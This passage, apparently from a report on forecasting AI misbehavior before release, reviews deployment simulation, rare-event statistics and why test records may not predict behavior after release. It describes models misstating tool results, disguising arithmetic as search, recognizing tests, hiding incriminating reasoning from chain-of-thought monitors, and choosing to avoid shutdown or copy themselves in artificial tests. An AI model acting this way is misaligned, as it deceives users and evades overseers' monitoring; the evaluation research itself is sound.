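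Ward and colleagues acknowledge some circularity in their tests, because GPT-4 wrote the questions and was also one of the models tested. They add that a model that answers multiple-choice questions consistently may not be consistent in other settings. Their results also show that a trait can depend on the earlier conversation. GPT-4 gave harmful answers at about the same rate whatever came earlier, but its own answers became less truthful after a long run of untruthful ones. An evaluator who tested it only in short conversations would have overestimated its truthfulness in some longer ones.

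## How accurately can an AI system's misbehavior be forecast before release?

A model's behavior can depend on the conversation so far, so a forecaster needs test conversations like the ones people will have with it. Developers often test instead with handwritten prompts, invented scenarios, or real prompts that made an earlier model misbehave. These tests help show what a model does under pressure, but the model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to its failure rate in ordinary use.

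OpenAI has forecast misbehavior by replaying ordinary conversations, and has compared the forecasts with what happened after release. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but one was off by a factor of 21. The method can't measure very rare misbehavior, so researchers have to forecast it in rougher ways.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Suppose OpenAI is about to release a new model. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and have the new model write the next reply. A language model grader then checks each reply for every kind of misbehavior on a list. If it flags 30 of 100,000 replies as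 harassment, the forecast harassment rate for the new model is 30 in 100,000.

The researchers then freeze the forecast and the grader's instructions. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rate with the forecast. This method is close to Dawid's prequential approach and doesn't require a hypothesis about the model's goals. But the researchers are forecasting how often the grader will flag a reply, which matches the rate of misbehavior only if the grader is accurate.

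The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven concern sensitive or forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's rates without having seen the outcomes, and applied the method to the earlier releases in hindsight.

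### What the simulation predicted well

Across 60 pairs of misbehavior category and release, the forecasts and the observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. The correlation was high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. In GPT-5.4's conversations, the grader flagged fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in fewer than 5. A forecaster who knew only which problems had been common before would also get a high correlation.

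OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the median forecasting error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

A developer may care most about whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the observed rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent). OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led to misbehavior, did so in 7 (54 percent). These tests cover only nine of the categories. With the rest included, the simulation was right 84 percent of the time.

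Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. Neither of the two models being compared had failed any of those tests, so the results didn't indicate a direction of change. Counting these as misses is reasonable, because a test that every model passes doesn't help forecast a change. Without them, however, the challenging prompts would score seven out of ten and the simulation nine out of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

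The replayed conversations can also reveal problems that nobody has put on the list. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. They also audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kind of misbehavior. If the auditing software catches anything that appears at least ten times, the audit was unlikely to miss a problem that affected 3 in 100,000 conversations, since it would have appeared about 20 times in that sample. The only evidence for that assumption is that the software caught one fairly common behavior in hindsight.

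### What the simulation missed

The table shows the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in seven of the 20 categories. Rates are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | Observed rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
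| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive, because the rate tripled and the simulation predicted nearly all of the increase. The forecast for calculator hacking would have misled anyone who relied on it, because it implied that the problem would almost disappear when it actually became three times as common.

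A forecaster could also assume that each rate will stay the same as in the last release. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation by using the logarithmic score, which penalizes inaccurate forecasts. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66 percent of the time (p = 0.66). So the study gives no reason to think that the simulation was better overall than repeating the old rates.

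The score gives common behaviors the most weight, so the comparison depended heavily on a few of them. The simulation's advantage on tool results and its disadvantage on fabricated facts almost exactly canceled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference. One release with 20 categories is therefore a small test, and a single better forecast could have reversed the result.

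Williams and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favors using GPT-5.2's rates as a forecast. The simulation gave the closer estimate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change that much, so she can't reserve the simulation for those categories and use the old rates for the rest.

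The simulation forecast misbehavior better than tests using challenging prompts did, with a lower penalty in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues produced the tests' forecasts by fitting a line in each category that related earlier models' test results to their rates of misbehavior in real use.

The main results use forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They had registered a first set before the release, on March 6, 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. A developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts, which did not do significantly better than either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the challenging prompts (p = 0.13).

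With the April forecasts, the p-values were 0.20 and 0.006. Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. One made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look worse. Correcting both gave the final p-values of 0.66 and 0.047. Williams and colleagues made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result against challenging prompts as confirmed.

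### Where the errors came from

A simulation can give a wrong forecast because it differs from the real service or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on the openings of its own real conversations. Any gap between its simulated and real rates of misbehavior must then come from the environment, such as different software or a search tool that returns different results. To measure the effect of the openings, they compared two simulations of GPT-5.4, one with openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and one with openings from its own.

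The two kinds of error can cancel. If the environment makes a behavior look half as common as it is, and the old openings make it look twice as common, the forecast will be right by luck. For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21.

This is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the systems that generated the simulated and real replies, and they report that they have since fixed it. But people seem to have used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. Openings from old conversations may be a worse guide when a new model can do things its predecessor could not, since users will then ask for new things.

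Even with the same model, rates of misbehavior changed from week to week. In the typical category, they varied more between weeks than from one release to the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest forecasting from only the most recent conversations, although their own forecasts used a longer period.

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a median error of 1.2 when the company simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. That figure measures only the error from the simulated environment, so it isn't comparable with the median forecast error of 1.5. According to the card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much for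 the observed rates to be comparable. Forecasters can build a track record only if they measure outcomes the same way before and after release, which is hard for a company that keeps improving its methods.

### Whether models can tell that it is a test

If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its test results will be a poor guide to its behavior in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from ordinary tests as evaluations, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones. The ordinary tests contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from users trying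 out the model or seeking help with homework.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 stated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018 percent in real use. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor its work in 62 to 76 percent of cases in those tests, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. The replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use on every measure.

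Replayed conversations can therefore provide evidence about whether a system is harmless only during tests, which ordinary tests can't do. If the system can't distinguish a replay from real use, it should misbehave equally often in both. But this works only for harm that a system has an opportunity to cause in an ordinary conversation. Also, GPT-5.2 did the classifying itself, and a more capable model might notice clues that it missed.

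### Coding agents and outside auditors

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to some network services.

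To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a third model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The simulated ending fooled this judge 11.6 percent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 percent of the time with all of it, about what random guessing would give. Because the researchers had tuned the simulator against the same kind of judge, this result doesn't guarantee that a simulation will forecast rates of misbehavior well.

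OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship model. The graders decided what to flag by reading the model's chain of thought, but the card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. The drop in flags could therefore mean that the model behaves better, that its reasoning reveals less, or both. OpenAI's evidence that the model can hide misbehavior comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. In other tests, GPT-6 Astra broke far fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

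Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons. An auditor could use WildChat to learn which problems are common, but not to detect small changes between releases.

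### What a clean record is worth

OpenAI acknowledges that, in these experiments, deployment simulation could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The failures that matter most may be much rarer. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe once in ten million conversations. The probability of seeing at least one in a simulation of a million conversations is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

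About nine times out of ten, the evaluator would see no catastrophes. If ten million people then had one conversation each with the model, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

A clean record still gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *q*, the probability of *n* clean conversations in a row is (1 − q)^n. This falls to 5 percent when *q* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound. A million clean conversations give a bound of 3 in a million. At that rate, a system that handles a billion conversations a day would fail about 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take about 30 million clean conversations.

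A Bayesian can ask directly how likely the clean record is to continue. The rule of succession, which assumes a uniform prior, implies that after *n* clean conversations, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After a million clean conversations, the probability that the next million will all be clean is therefore only about 50 percent. It is about 9 percent for the next ten million and about 0.1 percent for the next billion.

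These numbers depend on the prior even after a million observations. Williams and colleagues use another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero. Under that prior, the probability of a second clean million is about 71 percent instead of 50. The clean record rules out high failure rates, but it can't show whether the true rate is one in two million or one in two billion, so the evaluator's forecast has to rely on what she believed about such rates before the test.

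Software engineers had described the same limit by 1993. That year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that a program that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing, unless the evaluator has other evidence that it is reliable. Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered the goal of fewer than one failure per billion hours, typical for critical aircraft systems, and concluded that nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

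Evaluators can run AI systems in parallel, so a billion tests are less far-fetched than a billion hours of flight, though evaluators still have to pay for the tests and check the results. All these calculations assume that future conversations will be like past ones, which is the most favorable case.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An evaluator who records only whether each reply was harmful misses how likely a harmful reply was. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the probability that a query leads to a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries that were both refused can have very different elicitation probabilities, and evaluators can use the higher ones to anticipate harmful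 replies when many more people use the model.

Evaluators can forecast how high elicitation probabilities, the chances that individual queries produce the misbehavior, will go by using extreme value theory. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. Only one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and only one in 1,000 is above 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent fell by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the number of queries grew tenfold. The method assumes that it will fall by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, to 4.5, then about 3.4, then about 2.5.

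| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

In general, write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The forecast is a straight line:

−log(−log Q(n)) = α log n + β

Jones and colleagues estimate α and β from the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extend the line. Extreme value theory predicts a straight line for a wide range of distributions, but only far enough into the tail, and the ten riskiest queries may not be that far out. Because the line depends on so few queries, a different test sample can also give a quite different forecast.

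Researchers tested one forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

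Whether a forecast is too high or too low matters for safety. The forecasts from the riskiest queries were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method, so a developer who relies on the riskiest queries will more often be too cautious than too confident.

Even when each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply, the risk across many queries can be high. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 on the same logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20.

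Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because a computer can calculate that without generating replies. But the model could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

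Jones and colleagues also forecast behavior closer to what people worry about in AI agents. They wrote questions in which a model could choose to gain power, avoid a shutdown, or copy itself elsewhere, and asked them with 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. When no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and they caution that a model may act differently when it isn't choosing from a list.

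The method assumes that the queries people send after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, only in larger numbers. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false. They point out that attackers may change their queries in response to what a model does, and that users may find new applications for more capable models. They also never checked a forecast for more than 500,000 queries, while the largest systems receive billions a day.

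### Making rare replies common enough to count

Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence partly because sampling enough replies to find a rare one takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much misbehavior a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. They gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests.

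They then found a way to estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled replies from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. This is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 500 replies has only a 5 percent chance of seeing even one. The unsafe version might give 100 harmful replies out of 500. If each of them was 2,000 times as probable under the unsafe version as under the original, she counts each as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply:

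(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000

Angell and colleagues needed a tenth to a twentieth as many replies as ordinary sampling to get about the same estimates. Their method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial systems rarely have. It also uses another language model to label harmful replies, so it misses any harm that the second model doesn't detect. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for deployment simulation. If researchers replayed risky conversations 100 times as often as ordinary ones, they could count each failure in a risky conversation as a hundredth of a failure.

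*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's internals. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a prompt leads to a reply of more than 8,000 words. She finds that a tenth of her prompts produce replies of more than 500 words. She varies those prompts, keeps the variations whose replies also exceed 500 words, and finds that a tenth of these produce more than 2,000. After another round, she finds that three tenths of the prompts that produce more than 2,000 words also produce more than 8,000. Her estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.003, and she didn't have to wait for a 3-in-1,000 event to happen by chance.

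Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long and repetitive replies, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. They tested ten open models for both behaviors, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long replies only. Their program generates prompts from random numbers, so the prompts may not resemble anything a person would type. The estimates changed substantially when the prompts were generated differently. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

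Even ordinary changes in wording can greatly affect how likely a model is to comply with a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the model was almost certain to refuse.

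Testing many wordings of a request helps with forecasting. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30 percent of the rephrased requests and used those estimates to forecast the highest risk among the rest. If one test request in 1,000 exceeds some level of risk, for example, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will. Their forecasts were close to the actual results. But they divided the requests at random, so wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, and the forecasts were never checked on a kind of request that was missing from the tested 30 percent.

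## Why does a good forecasting record not settle behavior in untested situations?

A forecaster's record covers only the situations in which somebody observed the outcome. For example, the probability of harm on each test is 0.001 under both hypothesis A (harmless everywhere) and hypothesis B (harmless only during tests), but under B it rises to 0.5 on each use after release.

The evaluator who gave B a prior probability of 0.1 forecasts harm on the first use after release with a probability of 0.0509.

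A colleague who starts with a probability of 0.001 for B gets a much lower number:

0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0015

One evaluator forecasts about a 5 percent chance of harm after release, and the other about 0.15 percent. Both gave the same forecast before every test, so no score or bet on the tests can show whose forecast for release is better. Suppose, as before, that harm would be a loss of 1,000 units and that releasing the system is otherwise worth 10. The first evaluator expects a loss of 50 and would hold the system back, while her colleague expects a loss of 1.5 and would release it.

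A few observations after release would bring the two evaluators closer to agreement. Ten harmless uses in a row have a probability of about 0.99 under A and 0.001 under B, so they would lower the first evaluator's probability for B from 0.1 to about 0.0001. She would learn more from those ten uses than from a million tests. A harmful act on the first use would instead raise her probability for B to 0.98 and her colleague's to 0.33. But that evidence would come too late if the act were the disaster they were supposed to prevent.

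### Exchangeable within a regime but not across regimes

A regime is a set of conditions under which people observe behavior, such as testing or deployment. If an evaluator judges her observations exchangeable within each regime but not between testing and deployment, her observations are partially exchangeable.

De Finetti's representation theorem extends to this case, with a separate hidden rate for each regime. Suppose the record contains *k₁* harmful acts in *n₁* tests and *k₂* harmful acts in *n₂* uses. Its probability has the form:

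P(record) = ∫∫ q₁^k₁ (1 − q₁)^(n₁−k₁) × q₂^k₂ (1 − q₂)^(n₂−k₂) dF(q₁, q₂)

Here *q₁* is the rate of harm in tests and *q₂* is the rate after release. *F* is the evaluator's distribution over pairs of rates, and it determines how much she can learn about one regime from the other. If she is certain the two rates are equal, tests and uses form a single exchangeable sequence, and she learns as much from each test as from each use after release. If she thinks the rates are unrelated, even a million tests won't change her forecast for release.

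The evaluator who considers A and B assigns a probability of 0.9 to the pair (0.001, 0.001) and 0.1 to the pair (0.001, 0.5). Both pairs have the same rate for tests, so the tests can't show whether she chose *F* well. According to Dawid, nobody can physically test even the judgment that the tests are exchangeable with one another.

Dawid gives an example in which a forecaster can learn across regimes. A mint produces an endless supply of coins, and someone can toss any of them as often as she likes. The forecaster thinks that the order of the coins carries no information, and neither does the order of the tosses of any one coin. She will then forecast as if the mint had a fixed distribution of biases and drew each coin's chance of heads from it. (Dawid regards the distribution and the chances as "instrumental fictions" that help her organize her uncertainty about the tosses.)

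An evaluator who tosses one coin a million times learns almost exactly how biased that coin is, but she has only one observation of what the mint produces. If regimes are like coins, testing a system in only one regime has the same limit. Suppose each regime has a harm rate of either 0.001 or 0.5, and she starts with a uniform prior for the share of regimes with the low rate. A million tests in one regime can establish that its rate is low. By the rule of succession, the probability that the next regime also has a low rate is then 2/3, so her forecast of harm there is about 17 percent. If she instead runs 1,000 tests in each of 20 regimes and finds a low rate in all of them, the probability rises to 21/22 and her forecast falls to about 2.4 percent.

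She therefore does better with 20,000 tests spread over many kinds of situation than with a million of the same kind. But the calculation assumes that deployment is drawn from the same distribution as the situations tested. Someone who takes B seriously thinks deployment differs from every test in a way that matters to the system, so she won't accept that assumption.

### Opinions merge where data arrive

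People often complain that Bayesian conclusions depend on personal priors. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the usual answer, which is that people whose priors are similar enough will eventually agree if they keep seeing the same evidence. If this answer worked for AI evaluation, the two evaluators would eventually agree about release.

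The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The online lecture QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out for two forecasters, with probabilities *P* and *Q* for an endless sequence of observations. After *n* observations, their disagreement is:

d_n = the largest value of |P(E | first n observations) − Q(E | first n observations)|

The comparison covers every event *E* in the rest of the sequence, so *d_n* is small only if the forecasters agree about the whole future, not just the next observation. Suppose every event with zero probability under *P* also has zero probability under *Q*. The theorem then implies that the disagreement shrinks to zero with probability one under *Q*. If the two forecasters give zero probability to exactly the same events, each is certain that they will come to agree.

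In the lecture's main example, a skeptic starts with a probability of 0.11 that a coin will land heads and an optimist starts with 0.89. The coin's actual chance of heads is 0.65. After 600 simulated tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. Their largest disagreement about the future falls more slowly, from 0.99 to 0.23. (The theorem strictly covers only sequences that the forecasters themselves consider possible, and each gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65. QuantEcon uses a different theorem to show that they still converge for this coin.)

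Merging can fail if the forecasters disagree about what is possible. An evaluator who is certain of A and one who is certain of B will never agree about use after release, however much of it they watch. The theorem applies to the evaluators who gave B probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, because neither ruled out anything the other allowed.

Suppose they will observe 1,000 tests followed by endless use. Before the first test, their largest disagreement about the future is 0.099, the difference between their probabilities for B. It is still 0.099 after the last test, and would be after a million more. Ten harmless uses would then reduce it to about 0.0001. As the theorem implies, they eventually agree, but it doesn't guarantee any agreement before they see data from use, which they will never see if the developer doesn't release the system.

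Dawid finds results like this one reassuring. He calls the general idea "Jeffreys's law": if data could never distinguish two theories, nobody needs to distinguish them, because they lead to the same predictions. He uses it to answer a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, an emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Dawid answers that enough testing over time will separate the two theories, since people can examine new emeralds after the date.

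Hypothesis B has the same form as "all emeralds are grue", with the end of testing in place of the date. Dawid's answer works for B too, because people can observe what the system does after release. But a developer has to decide whether to release the system before she can make those observations, whereas a jeweler loses little by waiting to see whether the next emerald is blue. Dawid also notes that his result that calibrated forecasters must come to agree applies only to the sequence that actually occurs, so they may still disagree about any other sequence.

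### Being right about everything one sees

Game theorists have studied how people can keep false beliefs without ever seeing evidence against them. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution to a game, each player does the best she can given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) weakens the second condition, requiring beliefs to be correct only about moves that actually occur. A player can therefore stay wrong about how others would respond to a move she never makes, because she never sees their response.

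Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009) with an invented game in which an international agency sets economic policy for two countries. Each country can either offer foreign investors a monopoly or make them compete. A unit of investment is worth a total of 3 to the country and the investor under a monopoly, and 4 under competition. The agency tells both countries to offer monopolies, but 10 percent of the time one of them refuses. The investor then puts everything into the other country, and the country that refused gets nothing.

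The agency's economists study the record and correctly find that offering a monopoly yields 3.3 on average while refusing yields zero. But if both countries refused at once, the investor would have no better option and would invest in both, giving each country a total of 4. The agency will never observe this, because its belief that refusing yields zero stops it from trying that policy.

Fudenberg and Levine compare this with a mistake that does get discovered. A dictator takes one unit of a peasant's corn in peacetime and all four units in wartime. An economist sees that revenue is higher when taxes are higher, and advises the dictator to take everything every year. The peasant stops planting, and revenue falls to zero. This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

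An AI developer can make either mistake with a perfect record of forecasting test results. If she wrongly believes that a system is safe, she will release it and discover her error, as the dictator did. But she may never discover that she was wrong to think a system dangerous, because she will keep it locked up. Fudenberg and Levine emphasize that this second mistake can last longer. They don't claim that the first is harmless, and for a safety evaluator it may be far more harmful, since a developer can withdraw a bad policy more easily than she can undo a catastrophe.

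They say players can escape a self-confirming equilibrium by experimenting with moves they don't usually make, or by working out how others would respond from knowledge of what the others want. If the agency knew the investor's payoffs, it could calculate that the investor would still invest in both countries under competition. Someone evaluating an AI system might hope to do the same by learning the system's goal. But in the game, the agency and the investor also agree about how investment works, whereas evaluators usually can't see an AI system's picture of the world.

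### What an observer can infer when she knows the goal

Bellot and colleagues ask how far an observer can forecast an agent's choices in a new situation if she knows its goal and has unlimited data on its past behavior. They make strong assumptions in her favor. The agent behaves as if it has a causal model of the world and always picks the decision it expects to serve its goal best. Its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the environment where people have observed it, a condition called grounding. The observer sees those effects and the utility of each outcome, meaning how well it serves the goal. The only thing she can't see is the agent's model.

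Now someone fixes one of the environment's variables at a value *z*. Many models fit the observer's data, and they may imply different effects of this change. For each model, she can compute the agent's preference gap between two decisions, *d* and *e*, which is the utility the agent would expect from *d* minus the utility it would expect from *e*. If some decision *d* has a positive gap over *e* under every model that fits, she can rule out *e*, which makes the agent weakly predictable. The agent is strongly predictable if she can rule out all decisions but one.

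Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability. The observer can rule out *e* if and only if, for some other decision *d*:

E_d[Y | c, z] P_d(c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] − {E_e[Y | c, z] P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)} / [P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)] > 0

Here *Y* is utility, on a scale from zero to one, and *c* is what the agent knows about the current case. P_d and E_d are the probabilities and averages that people have observed when the agent takes decision *d*. To apply the formula, the observer assumes the worst case for *d* wherever nobody has seen the effect of *z*, which is that *d* would fail completely and *e* would succeed completely. If *d* still has the higher expected utility, the agent won't choose *e*, whichever model it has. Otherwise, some model that fits all the data would lead the agent to prefer *e*.

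For example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Of every 100 patients, 40 already have the blood pressure that a second drug would produce. Treatment 0 works for 20 of those 40, and treatment 1 works for all 40. The other 60 have a different blood pressure, so nobody has seen how either treatment would affect them once the second drug had changed it. The developer now wants to use the AI for patients who all take the second drug.

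In this example the agent has no further information about each patient, so both denominators equal one. The worst case for treatment 1 is that it fails for all 60 of the other patients while treatment 0 works for all of them:

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

The worst case for treatment 0 is the reverse:

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the same record but have very different success rates for patients who take the second drug. In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

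The result is as much a problem for inferring goals as for extending a forecasting record, because the observer already knows the system's goal. Even someone who knew for certain that an AI system wants to help its users would not know what it would do in an unfamiliar situation if she couldn't tell what it thought would help.

Better coverage can remove the difficulty. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients already had the blood pressure in question, and that treatment 1 worked for 80 of them and treatment 0 for 20. Even if the other ten patients would do well only on treatment 0, treatment 1's success rate would be higher by 0.8 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. As the condition becomes rarer in the record, this lower bound on treatment 1's advantage falls toward −1, its value when she has no data. A record made up entirely of tests has no data on the condition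 "nobody is testing".

The bounds also get wider as the assumptions become more realistic:

| What the observer assumes about the medical AI | Lowest possible gap in favor of treatment 1 | Lowest possible gap in favor of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs are exactly right and it pursues the observed goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues a stand-in for the goal, which counts at least 90 percent of the real successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
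| It pursues a goal that may be unrelated to the observed one | −1 | −1 |

Bellot and colleagues also prove that the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains, if she knows that something about a variable will change but not how.

These are worst-case results, so they give full weight to strange models, such as one where a treatment that has helped everyone who received it would help no one else. A forecaster who finds such models unlikely can make a much more precise forecast. She may well be right, but the added precision comes from her opinion about which models are plausible, and forecasters who disagree about that can't use the record to decide who is right. Bellot and colleagues show that knowing the causal structure, in addition to past choices, can justify narrower bounds.

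### Tests that a system can recognize and tests that nobody can run

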